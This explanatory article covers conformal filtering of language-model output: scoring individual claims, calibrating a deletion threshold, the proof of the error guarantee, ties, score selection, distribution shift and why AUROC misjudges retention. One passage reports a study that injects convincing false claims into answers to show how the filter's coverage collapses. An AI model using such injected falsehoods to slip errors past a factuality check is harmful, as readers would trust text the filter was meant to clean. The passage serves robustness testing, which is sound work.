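# Scoring the reliability of individual language-model claims for conformal filtering

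## What is conformal filtering of claims, and where does the score enter?

Conformal filtering is a method for removing false statements from text written by a language model. Software splits the model's answer into claims (short statements that a reader could check one at a time), gives each claim a score for how reliable it looks, and deletes every claim that scores below a cutoff. Many fact-checking tools do something similar, but conformal filtering adds a rule for setting the cutoff. The rule uses earlier answers whose claims someone has checked, and a theorem guarantees that filtered answers will contain an error no more often than a limit the user chooses. The name comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that provides error guarantees for the output of any predictive model without assumptions about how the model works.

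Such filters are still useful as models improve. AA-Omniscience is a broad test of factual questions, and its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the correct answer. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Some strong models guess much less often, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These rates don't measure the share of false claims in long answers, where filtering is most useful. A biography may get the career right and the birth date wrong, and discarding the whole text because of the date would also remove many correct sentences.

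### From answer to filtered answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, using GPT-4, which is now an old model. One of their examples shows all the steps.

GPT-4 wrote a short biography of Michael Valpy. This raw answer described him as a Canadian journalist, author and lecturer, born in Toronto in 1942. It also named his newspaper (*The Globe and Mail*), mentioned his books and teaching, and said he had been nominated three times for a Governor General's Award. GPT-4 was then prompted to break the text into small, independent claims without adding any information. The claims need to be independent because the filter deletes them one by one, and a claim such as "he also won it twice" makes no sense if the claim it refers to has been deleted.

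Each claim then receives a claim score, which is higher for claims judged more reliable. The scoring method has no access to the truth about the claim. The filter keeps the claims that score strictly above a threshold and deletes the rest. GPT-4 is then prompted to merge the remaining claims into readable prose, again without adding anything. In Valpy's case, the merged text kept the profession, the newspaper, the books and the teaching, but not the birth date, the birthplace or the award nominations.

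Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the merged text makes exactly the claims that survived filtering, but a language model can add or drop claims while smoothing the prose. They propose showing the list of surviving claims next to the text so that a reader can compare the two.

A filter of this kind can only remove claims, not correct false ones or supply missing ones. Another of their examples is a mathematics problem that asks for the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the imaginary unit. GPT-4 evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i and so got the wrong total, 3i. The filter removed the bad step and the total, leaving the partial solution i + i⁻²⁵ + i, which is correct but still has one term to evaluate.

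### Where claim scores come from

Researchers have built claim scores from five kinds of signal:

- Agreement across samples: the scorer draws several more answers to the same prompt and records how many of them support the claim, which gives the frequency score.
- Token probabilities: the model answers a true-or-false question about the claim, and the score is the probability it puts on the word or letter for "true" (the self-evaluation probability).
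- Stated confidence: the model writes out a number for how likely the claim is to be correct (verbalized confidence).
- Retrieved evidence: a system compares the claim with a reference text, such as a Wikipedia page, and measures how well the text backs it (a support score).
- Trained verifiers: a separate model, trained on labeled examples, judges whether the claim is true or supported.

Most later work starts from the frequency score. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) describes a version that takes five fresh answers, counts each as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it does not mention it and −1 if it contradicts it, and averages the results. A claim that three answers support and two omit gets 0.6.

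To decide whether a score of 0.6 is high enough to keep a claim, the filter needs some answers whose claims are already known to be true or false. The score alone isn't enough, because 0.6 doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true.

### Setting the threshold

The true-or-false verdict on a claim is its label, and whoever gives the verdict is the labeler. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled claims by hand. They took the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets, looked up GPT-4's claims on Google and sorted them into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false. They passed the factual and subjective claims and failed the rest. From here on, "true" therefore means "the labeler passed it", and what the guarantee means depends on how strict or careful the labeler is. Many later teams let a language model do the labeling, which introduces other problems.

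*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a claim's label, which comes from checking the claim against a reference, from its score, which is an estimate that the filter uses to rank claims. The two can look alike, especially when models produce both. Labels exist only for answers that someone has set aside and checked. The checked answers reserved for choosing the threshold form the calibration set.

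Each answer in the calibration set has a safe threshold, which is the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true. Since the filter keeps only claims that score strictly above the threshold, the safe threshold equals the score of the answer's highest-scored false claim. For example, an answer might have four claims: a true one at 0.90, a false one at 0.55, a true one at 0.50 and a false one at 0.20. Its safe threshold is 0.55. At that threshold, the filter also removes the true claim at 0.50, because it scores below a false one.

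An answer with no false claims needs no threshold at all. Its safe threshold is "none", which ranks below every number.

Cherian and colleagues call the safe threshold the "conformity score", and *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) calls it the "conformal score". Both names are easy to confuse with the claim score, which is computed for a single claim without labels, whereas the safe threshold is computed for a whole answer and requires labels.

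Now suppose the calibration set holds nine answers, with these safe thresholds in order:

none, none, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

The user chooses an error level α, the largest acceptable probability that a filtered answer contains a false claim. If α = 0.2, the target is for 1 − α, or 80%, of answers to be free of false claims. With n calibration answers, the method computes (n + 1)(1 − α), rounds up if necessary, and takes the safe threshold at that place in the ordered list. Here (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest safe threshold is 0.70, which becomes the threshold for all future answers.

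A new answer contains five claims, scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40. The filter keeps the first three and removes the other two without anyone checking whether they are false.

The same nine answers show what a different choice of α would do to that new answer.

| Error level α | Place in the list | Threshold | Claims kept, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5th | 0.30 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7th | 0.55 | 4 |
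| 0.2 | 8th | 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9th | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10th | no such value | 0 |

In the last row, the calibration set is too small for the chosen α. At α = 0.05, the threshold would be the tenth value in a list of nine, so the only safe option is to delete every claim. With n calibration answers, the smallest α that gives a usable threshold is 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 for nine answers.

The word "strictly" also matters here, because the threshold of 0.70 is itself the score of a false claim in one of the calibration answers, and a rule that kept claims at or above the threshold would keep that claim. Mohri and Hashimoto write their rule that way, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, keep only claims above the threshold.

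### What the guarantee covers

In words: if the new prompt and its answer come from the same source as the calibration examples (the exact condition is called exchangeability), then the probability that the filtered answer contains any false claim is at most α. In symbols, let A be the list of claims in the new answer, s(c) the score of claim c, and τ the calibrated threshold. The filter keeps

F(A) = {c in A : s(c) > τ}

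and the guarantee is

P(every claim in F(A) is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee applies to whole answers. An 80% target means that at least 80% of filtered answers contain no false claims, not that 80% of the surviving claims are true. An answer with one small error among twenty claims therefore counts as a failure, just like an answer that is wrong throughout. Mohri and Hashimoto found that only about a quarter of GPT-4's unfiltered biographies had no false claims. Cherian and colleagues, working with biographies from the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, allowed up to three false claims per biography in their main results, because allowing none would have meant either a weak guarantee or very little remaining text.

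The guarantee is also an average over prompts. A filter can reach 80% overall while doing much better on famous people and much worse on obscure ones. When Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, the original method's error rate varied from group to group. A user who asks only about minor historical figures is therefore not guaranteed 80%.

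The average also covers possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 labeled answers in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. On average, the share of error-free answers closely matched the target. Across individual splits, the share had a standard deviation of about 0.09, though testing on only 25 answers at a time must account for part of that. Someone who labels one small calibration set and uses its threshold for a year may therefore get a share above or below the target for that whole year.

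### Valid, and then useful

The claim score enters this procedure at two points. It determines the safe thresholds of the calibration answers and which claims in a new answer are kept. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem also covers their baseline that scores claims at random.

A poor score makes the filter remove more text. In the example of nine answers, a better score might rank the highest-scoring false claims lower, so that the safe thresholds of 0.70 and 0.90 fall to 0.35 and 0.50. The eighth smallest threshold would then be 0.50. If the new answer's claims scored as before, four of them would survive instead of three, with α still at 0.2.

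Any claim score should be evaluated on both coverage and retention. Coverage is the share of filtered answers that contain no false claim, and comparing it with the target 1 − α shows whether the guarantee is valid. Retention is the share of all claims that survive filtering. In the worked example, the new answer keeps three of its five claims, so its retention is 60%.

Coverage alone is a poor measure of quality because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. A filter that deletes every claim therefore has perfect coverage. Chen and colleagues found that, at high coverage targets, filters achieved their coverage partly by returning empty answers.

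Retention varies a great deal with the task. With the frequency score, Mohri and Hashimoto brought biographies up to about 80% coverage while keeping around half the claims. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4 started from about 75%, and filtering added some 15 percentage points while removing only a tenth of the claims. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often a shingles vaccine is required, and it gave four sentences of advice about ages, doses and timing. Filtering with the frequency score at α = 0.1 deleted nearly all of that advice.

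A random score can meet the same α as a perfect score, but it is as likely to delete a true claim as a false one, while a perfect score would remove any false claims and nothing else.

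## Why does the error guarantee hold whichever score is used?

The proof of the guarantee does not depend on how well the score separates true claims from false ones. It does require that the score be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels, and that the new answer come from the same source as the calibration answers. If either condition fails, coverage can fall well below the target.

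### The proof

A fixed score is a rule, the same for every answer, that takes a prompt and the claims in its answer and returns a number for each claim. Together with the labels, it reduces each calibration answer to one number, the score of its highest-scored false claim. These numbers are the answers' safe thresholds, written r₁, …, rₙ. The new answer also has a safe threshold, r_new, which is unknown because its claims are unlabeled, but the proof requires only that it exists.

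Adding one new answer from the same source to the nine earlier calibration answers gives ten answers. Exchangeability means that shuffling these answers, along with their labels, would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Since the same rule produced all ten safe thresholds, shuffling would leave the joint distribution of the thresholds unchanged too. Ignoring ties for now, the new answer's threshold therefore has probability 1/10 of holding each rank from smallest to largest.

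With α = 0.2, the calibrated threshold τ is the eighth smallest of the nine calibration values. The new answer's safe threshold is at or below τ exactly when it is among the eight smallest of all ten values, which has probability 8/10. In that case, none of the answer's false claims scores above τ. The filter keeps only claims that score above τ, so it deletes every false claim.

For n calibration answers, let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The same argument gives

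P(r_new ≤ τ) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, and so less than 1/(n + 1) to the probability. That gives both halves of Mohri and Hashimoto's Theorem 4.1:

1 − α ≤ P(every claim kept is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

As in the worked example, α must be at least 1/(n + 1). Mohri and Hashimoto also assume that no two safe thresholds are equal. The upper bound also requires that raising the threshold never turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. This holds if the merging step neither adds nor drops claims.

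The lower bound protects the reader from errors, and the upper bound limits how much more cautious the filter can be than the user asked. With 25 calibration answers and an 80% target, k is 21 and coverage is 21/26, or 80.8%. The upper bound can fail when answers tie, as those with no false claims do, because they all have the same safe threshold, "none". If 75% of unfiltered answers are already correct and the user asks for only 60%, the filter will usually delete nothing and coverage will be about 75%.

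The same proof works for weaker guarantees, such as Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true. They redefine the safe threshold as the lowest one for which that fraction holds there and at every higher threshold, and the ranking argument applies unchanged. Only the lower bound still holds, because removing a true claim can reduce the fraction. They found that this looser standard gained little in practice.

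### Scores that carry no information

Mohri and Hashimoto's random baseline draws each claim's score from a normal distribution. An answer's safe threshold is then the largest of the random scores given to its false claims. The new answer's claims are scored in the same way, so the rank of its safe threshold is still uniform and the guarantee holds.

Suppose the score is random, every answer contains five false claims, and the calibration set is large. Every claim then has the same chance p of surviving. The filter must remove all five false claims in 80% of answers, so (1 − p)⁵ = 0.8, which makes p about 4%. The filter meets its target, but it deletes about 96% of the true claims as well as the false ones.

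Suppose every claim gets the same score, 0.5. An answer with any false claim then has a safe threshold of 0.5, and an answer without one has "none". In a set of nine calibration answers where two are free of errors, the eighth smallest value is 0.5. No claim scores above 0.5, so the filter returns nothing, and coverage is 100%. If at least eight of the nine answers had been free of errors, the threshold would have been "none" and the filter would have kept everything. With a constant score, the filter therefore either keeps all claims or removes them all, and the lower bound on coverage holds in both cases.

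The guarantee holds only because the filter keeps only claims scoring strictly above the threshold. If it also kept claims scoring exactly at the threshold, it would keep every claim in the nine-answer example, and coverage would fall to the share of answers that had no errors before filtering.

### Ties and added noise

Ties are a common problem, and the constant score is an extreme case. A frequency score that counts how many of five fresh answers contain a claim can take only six values, so many claims share a score and many answers share a safe threshold.

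With a strict filter, ties cannot break the guarantee. If tied answers are ordered at random, the new answer is still among the first k with probability k/(n + 1), and whenever it is, its safe threshold is at or below τ. Ties can only add cases in which the filter succeeds.

Tied scores do make the filter delete more text. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, so that τ is the 90th smallest safe threshold. Eighty answers have safe thresholds of 0.6 or less, fifteen have exactly 0.8, and four have 1.0. The 90th value is 0.8, so the filter deletes every claim that scores 0.8 or less. Coverage is then about 95%, five points more than the user asked for, because the filter deletes all the claims tied at 0.8.

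Adding a little random noise to each score separates the tied claims. The threshold now falls partway through the group at 0.8, so some of those claims survive and coverage returns to about 90%. Like a random score, the noise preserves the guarantee because it is applied to every answer in the same way. But it adds no information, and chance decides which of the claims at 0.8 the reader sees.

Mohri and Hashimoto first broke ties in their frequency score with GPT-4's stated confidence, then added noise drawn from N(0, 0.001). They reused the same noise for every score they compared, so that chance differences in the noise would not affect the comparison. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, also had ties, because their confidence ratings between 0 and 1 clustered on a few values. They replaced each rating with a random number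 within 0.01 of it. They report that the exact width of this range made no significant difference as long as it roughly matched the spacing of the original ratings.

### What "fixed" rules out

A score built from the calibration labels could give 0 to every calibration claim labeled false and 1 to every other claim, including those in new answers. No false claim in the calibration set would score above 0, so the threshold would be at most 0 and the filter would keep every claim in a new answer. The filter would look perfect on the calibration data, but its real coverage would be that of unfiltered text.

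The memorizing score breaks the guarantee because it uses the calibration answers' labels but not the new answer's, so the new answer is no longer interchangeable with the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto also tested an "oracle" score that gives true claims 1 and false claims 0, as a ceiling on what any score could achieve. The oracle score uses labels too, but it is valid because it scores the new answer the same way as the calibration answers. It can't be used in practice because the new answer's labels are unknown.

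Choosing among several scores creates a milder form of the same asymmetry. Suppose a developer tries five fixed scores on the calibration set and adopts the one that keeps the most claims. Each score is valid by itself. The winner, however, probably owes part of its success to luck, in that its false claims happened to score low in this particular set. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, call this cherry-picking and prove a limit on the damage. They study prediction sets, such as an interval meant to contain an unknown number, where the aim is a narrow interval rather than a long text. Their proof needs only one number per example and a cutoff, which a claim filter also has. For K candidates and n independent calibration examples, coverage is at least

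(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − (√(log(2K)/2) + 1/3)/√n.

For five candidates and a 90% target, this guarantees about 77% coverage with 100 calibration examples and about 86% with 1,000. The number of candidates matters much less than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, going from five candidates to fifty lowers the guaranteed coverage by only another 1.4 percentage points.

These are worst-case lower bounds. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) compares two approaches in simulations where the candidates are regression models and the target is 90%. One approach chooses the model and sets the threshold on the same data, and the other uses half of the data for each step.

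| Candidates | Calibration examples | Coverage, same data for both | Coverage, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 100 | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| 1,600 | 100 | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| 200 | 50 | 81.1% | 92.0% |
| 200 | 600 | 89.8% | 89.9% |

Picking between two fixed scores did almost no harm, and the same was true of picking among 200 with 600 examples. The combination to avoid is many candidates and few labels. It is easy to add candidates without noticing, because rewording the scoring prompt after seeing how much text survived on the calibration set counts as trying another one.

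The standard remedy is to split the labeled answers, using one set to fit or choose the score and another to calibrate the threshold. The score is then fixed before calibration starts, and Yang and Kuchibhotla prove that this restores the full 1 − α guarantee. Cherian and colleagues, for example, used 1,421 medical questions to tune a weighted combination of four scores, then calibrated and tested on the remaining questions.

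Splitting the labeled examples leaves fewer for each step, which does the most harm when labels are scarce. In Liang and colleagues' simulation with 50 examples and 200 candidates, the split method produced intervals 19% wider than those from the best single candidate. A filter would similarly keep fewer claims.

They propose a way to avoid the split. For each possible value of the unknown outcome, their method adds the new example to the calibration data with that value filled in, then selects a model from the enlarged set. This restores the guarantee because the selection treats the new example the same way as the others. In the same simulation, the method's intervals were only 7% wider than the best candidate's. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) states more generally that selection preserves the guarantee if shuffling the calibration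 and test points together cannot change which score is selected. Applied directly to claims, the method would have to try every possible labeling of a new answer, which means about a million labelings for an answer with twenty claims. Using a spare set of labels is much simpler if enough labels are available.

A developer might also select among filters after calibration, for example by running five calibrated filters on each new answer and showing the longest output. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing the most attractive of several valid results can invalidate the guarantee. In the worst case, the five filters fail on different answers, each by keeping too much. The developer would then show the faulty output every time any filter failed, so five filters with an error level of 10% could produce errors in half of all answers.

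A majority vote is safer. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) describes a majority-vote rule from Gasparin and Ramdas that has coverage of at least 1 − 2α, regardless of how the individual results depend on one another. The equivalent rule for filtering keeps a claim only if more than half of the filters keep it. A false claim gets through only when most of the filters fail on the same answer, which happens with probability at most 2α.

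### What the guarantee averages over

Even with a properly fixed score, the long-run coverage of a single calibrated threshold may miss the target. If there are no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For an 80% target, its standard deviation is about 8 percentage points with 25 calibration answers (the number Mohri and Hashimoto used in each split), 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000.

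The average over prompts can hide larger gaps between groups, such as famous and obscure people in Cherian and colleagues' biographies. Setting a separate threshold for each group can help if the groups are known in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage may be far below the stated level on any subset someone picks out as interesting, not just on particular topics.

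The error guarantee covers all answers, including those the filter leaves empty, but readers only read answers that still contain text. Suppose a filter with a 90% target processes 100 answers, of which 40 come out empty and 10 contain a false claim. The filter has met its target, yet 10 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 17%, contain an error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a fix for selections of this general kind, which is to compute the threshold only from calibration examples that would have passed the same selection.

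### When new answers come from a different source

The exchangeability assumption applies to the whole process that produces a scored and labeled answer: the prompts, the model that writes the answers, the software that splits them into claims, the scorer and the labeler. Replacing the model with a newer version can violate the assumption. A gradual change in what users ask can also violate it, a limitation that Cherian and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

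Some changes are harmless. If false claims score lower in the new answers than in the calibration answers, safe thresholds fall and coverage rises above the target. The guarantee fails when false claims score higher or there are more of them, making it more likely that at least one passes the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds with two different calibration sets. Small open models with access to a reference text wrote the test answers, which covered biographies, mathematics problems and factual questions. One calibration set was the 50 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled, with claims written by GPT-4. The other was 50 prompts answered by the same small model that wrote the test answers.

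Calibrating on GPT-4's claims left coverage below the target in several cases when Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, wrote and scored the answers. The shortfall was worst at high targets and on the mathematics problems. Some scores based on comparing claims with the reference text did keep coverage at the target, but their power was very low, meaning that few true claims survived. These scores were also not dependable, because they behaved differently when Chen and colleagues switched to models from the Llama and SmolLM2 families.

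The experiment changes several things at once, so the drop in coverage cannot be attributed to the change of model alone. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled their claims by hand, while Chen and colleagues mostly relied on a language model for labels, and GPT-4 had written its answers without a reference text. The experiment is still a realistic test of what happens when a developer reuses somebody else's labeled data, because all of these things would usually change together.

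In their next experiment, which was deliberately adversarial, they replaced a share of the true claims in each test answer with false ones written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They prompted it for errors that a model could plausibly make given the question and the reference text. They used a false claim only if the model, when prompted, classified the claim as one it might have produced itself. They left the calibration answers unchanged.

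Chen and colleagues injected false claims at rates of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Coverage dropped sharply as the rate rose in the tests with Qwen3-4B on the biographies. It recovered somewhat at very high targets, but only because the filter then deleted most of the true claims too.

Even a low rate of injected false claims does a lot of damage, partly because the guarantee applies to whole answers. At a rate of 0.1, an answer with twenty true claims gets two false ones, and the filter has to catch both. If the filter missed each injected claim 10% of the time, independently, at least one would get through in 19% of answers with two injected claims, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. The injected claims were also selected to be convincing, so the results describe an adversary or a very unlucky shift better than ordinary use.

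The obvious defense is to calibrate on answers that contain the same kind of error. Chen and colleagues held the injection rate in the test answers at 0.25 and varied it in the calibration answers. At a calibration rate of 0.1, coverage was still far below the target. At 0.25, coverage returned to the target, as the theorem predicts, because the two sets of answers were exchangeable again. A developer would rarely know the right rate in advance, and a guess that is too low leaves coverage below the target.

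Matching the rates restored coverage but not the usefulness of the text. With 25% injected claims in both sets, far fewer answers kept any claims than when neither set had injected claims. The scores did not separate the injected errors from true claims, so many calibration answers had a false claim near the top of the ranking. That raised the threshold, and the filter met its target largely by returning empty answers.

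## Why does one score keep more claims than another, and how should that be measured?

Ordinary errors raise the threshold in the same way as the errors Chen and colleagues injected, but by less. How much text a score keeps depends mostly on how high it ranks the most convincing false claims, and several popular measures of score quality barely reflect this.

### A few confident errors set the threshold

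An answer's safe threshold is the score of its highest-scored false claim, and the calibrated threshold τ is a high quantile of these safe thresholds. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, τ is the tenth-highest safe threshold. Ten high-scored false claims, each from a different answer, therefore determine how much text the filter removes from every future answer, including answers with no errors.

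An experiment in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how steep the effect can be. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, searched Wikipedia passages and answered 60 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several pieces of evidence. Each claim received a support score based on its similarity to the retrieved passages. GPT-6 Luna also judged whether the passages supported each claim. Rehman and Yeh split the answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Before filtering, 81% of answers had no unsupported claims, so a typical calibration set had only five or six answers with an unsupported claim.

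| Target (1 − α) | Place of τ among 30 safe thresholds | Claims kept | Answers with any text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25th | 93% | 98% |
| 85% | 27th | 74% | 88% |
| 90% | 28th | 62% | 80% |
| 92.5% | 29th | 49% | 67% |
| 95% | 30th | 24% | 36% |

Moving the threshold from the 29th place to the 30th removes half of the remaining text. At the 30th place, a single error, the highest-scoring one in the calibration set, sets the threshold for every output.

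The rest of the ranking matters much less. Suppose a calibration answer has false claims scored at 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10. Lowering the second and third to zero leaves that answer's safe threshold at 0.80, whereas lowering only the first, to 0.50, may reduce τ for all answers. Raising the scores of true claims may not help either. If τ is 0.70, a true claim raised from 0.20 to 0.60 is still removed.

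Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object to this dependence on one extreme claim per answer. They argue that it ignores the information in the other claims' scores, and that a scoring mistake on that one claim can raise the threshold and remove many true claims. The criticism is fair, but no choice of score removes the dependence. If the guarantee forbids any false claim and the filter judges claims one at a time against a single threshold, the threshold has to exceed the highest-scoring false claim in most answers. A developer can avoid this only by changing the filtering rule, for instance to judge several claims jointly, or by weakening the guarantee. Cherian and colleagues weakened it by allowing three false claims per biography, which lowers an answer's safe threshold to the score of its fourth-highest-scoring false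 claim.

### The order of claims matters, and the scale does not

In the worked example from the first section, τ was 0.70 and the new answer's claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40. If a developer squares every score in the example, the threshold becomes 0.49 and the claims score about 0.90, 0.72, 0.52, 0.36 and 0.16, so the filter keeps the same three claims.

The same holds for any strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, applied to every claim in every answer. It preserves the order of all the claims, so each answer has the same highest-scoring false claim and the same calibration answer supplies the threshold. A model that gives 0.95 to claims that are right only 60% of the time is badly overconfident, but this doesn't hurt the filter if the scores put the claims in a good order.

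The function has to be *strictly* increasing. For example, rounding to one decimal place turns both the threshold of 0.70 and the claim's score of 0.72 into 0.7, and the filter deletes the claim because its score now ties with the threshold.

Because one threshold serves all answers, the order has to be right across answers as well as within them. Consider a score that runs higher for famous people than for obscure ones:

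| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Obscure people | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Within every biography, this score separates true claims from false ones perfectly. But if half of the biographies are about famous people and most of those contain an error, τ will be 0.7 and the filter will delete every true claim about an obscure person. Subtracting 0.3 from all the scores for famous people would lower τ to 0.4 and keep every true claim. Because this correction treats the two groups differently, it isn't a single increasing function of the score, so it can change which claims the filter keeps.

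Mohri and Hashimoto tested replacing each claim's score with its rank within its own answer, divided by the number of claims, so that the top claim in every answer gets 1. This made the filter remove a more uniform percentage of claims from each answer, but it removed more claims overall. Ranking within answers hides the difference between an answer whose claims all seem reliable and one whose claims all seem doubtful. The first answer loses its lowest-ranked claims even if they are true. In the second, a false claim may rank first and so get a 1. If that happens in clearly more than a share α of calibration answers, the threshold is 1 and the filter removes every claim.

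### What a random score would keep

Retention depends on how many false claims each answer contains, so 40% could be good on one dataset and poor on another. The retention of a random score on the same dataset gives a baseline.

Take an answer with m claims, f of them false, in random order. A true claim is equally likely to fall into any of the f + 1 positions relative to the false claims: above all of them, between two neighbors, or below all of them. Its chance of ranking above all the false claims is therefore 1/(f + 1). With m − f true claims, the expected number above the top false claim is

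(m − f)/(f + 1).

If an answer has 20 claims in random order and one is false, an average of 9.5 true claims rank above the false one. With four false claims, an average of 3.2 true claims rank above the highest-ranked false one, and with nine, the average is 1.1. A score that places five true claims above the highest-ranked false one in a typical answer is therefore worse than chance when one claim is false and much better than chance when nine are.

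This baseline assumes that each answer gets its own safe threshold, which nobody knows for a new answer. A calibrated filter uses one threshold for all answers, and a random score then does far worse. The earlier calculation for random scores generalizes: if every answer has f false claims and the calibration set is large, each claim survives with probability

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/f).

With one false claim per answer and α = 0.1, the shared threshold keeps 10% of the true claims, whereas individual safe thresholds would keep 50%. In the earlier case of five false claims and α = 0.2, the shared threshold kept about 4%, and individual ones would keep 17%. The shared threshold keeps less, even though it tolerates some errors, because it has to be above the highest-scoring false claim in nearly every answer, and in most answers that claim scores far below τ.

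### Equal AUROC, different results

The usual way to grade a claim score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) gives the formula as an average over all pairs of one true claim and one false claim. A pair counts 1 if the true claim scores higher, 1/2 if the two tie and 0 if the false claim scores higher. A score that ranks every true claim above every false one therefore gets an AUROC of 1, and a random score gets about 0.5.

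Now take nine calibration answers with 20 true claims and 4 false ones in total, where the false claims are in four different answers. Two scores make different mistakes:

- Score A ranks one false claim above all 20 true claims and the other three below all of them.
- Score B ranks each of the four false claims above exactly 5 true claims and below the other 15.

There are 80 pairs. Score A ranks 3 × 20 = 60 of them correctly, and score B ranks 4 × 15 = 60 correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

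Five of the nine answers have no false claim, so the safe thresholds, in order, are "none" five times and then the scores of the four false claims. For simplicity, the table applies each threshold to the claims in the same nine answers.

| α | Place of τ | τ is the score of | True claims kept, A | True claims kept, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9th | the highest false claim | 0 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 8th | the second-highest false claim | 20 | 15 |
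| 0.5 | 5th | no claim ("none") | 20 | 20 |

At α = 0.1, score A keeps no true claims and score B keeps three quarters of them, but at α = 0.2, A is better. This is because A makes one very confident error in nine answers. At α = 0.2, that failure rate is acceptable, so the filter can let the error through and keep everything else. At α = 0.1, it has to remove all the text to exclude the error. Which score is better therefore depends on α, which AUROC does not take into account.

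Two scores with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many items they find. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of anomaly detection, where a system flags items that look unusual compared with a calibration set of normal items. In claim filtering, true claims correspond to the anomalies because they have to stand out above the false ones. The simulation used 1,000 calibration items and had 50 anomalies in every 1,000 test items, and the system limited the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 10%. One score with an AUROC of 0.9 found 49.5% of the anomalies, while another with the same AUROC found 0.02%. A third score, with a lower AUROC of 0.8, found 9.6%, far more than the second.

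The two scores with equal AUROC differ at the extreme end of the ranking. At a cutoff that only 0.5% of normal items exceed, the better score catches about 55% of anomalies and the worse one about 4%. The worse score has the same AUROC because it ranks nearly all anomalies moderately high, but that doesn't help a system with a strict cutoff. The error criterion here covers a whole batch of items instead of a single answer, so the exact figures don't carry over to claim filters, but strict filters also depend on the extreme end of the ranking.

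The same problem came up earlier in research on search rankings. *General Framework for Binary Classification on Top Samples* (2020) describes methods that maximize the number of relevant items ranked above the highest-ranked irrelevant one. At the smallest usable α, a claim filter's threshold is the score of the highest-scored false claim in the whole calibration set, so the number of true claims above the threshold is the equivalent count. In *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* (2014), an algorithm built to maximize this count did significantly better on it than standard methods such as logistic regression, although their AUROC was similar on most datasets.

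Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, found similar reversals with language models. They filtered step-by-step solutions, keeping the steps up to the first one whose estimated risk of error exceeded a calibrated threshold. They compared five scores on six datasets at α = 0.05. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score with the best AUROC combined a process reward model (a model trained to rate individual steps) with other features of the solution. The reward model alone had a lower AUROC but kept more steps.

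Part of the reason is specific to their rule, under which one correct step with a bad score near the beginning cuts off everything after it. The scores that used the reward model were still the strongest overall, so AUROC can separate a good score from a poor one, but it is unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

AUROC also doesn't change with the share of claims that are false, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses it to compare settings with different error rates. But that share does affect how much text a filter keeps. When answers contain more false claims, at least one is more likely to pass the filter, so meeting the same target requires a higher threshold, which removes more text even if the AUROC is identical.

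### Measuring what survives

One can run the filter and measure its output instead of grading the score. Four small answers are enough to show how the measures differ.

| Answer | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 true, 0 false | 4 true, 0 false |
| 2 | 4 true, 1 false | 2 true, 0 false |
| 3 | 3 true, 2 false | 2 true, 1 false |
| 4 | 3 true, 1 false | empty |

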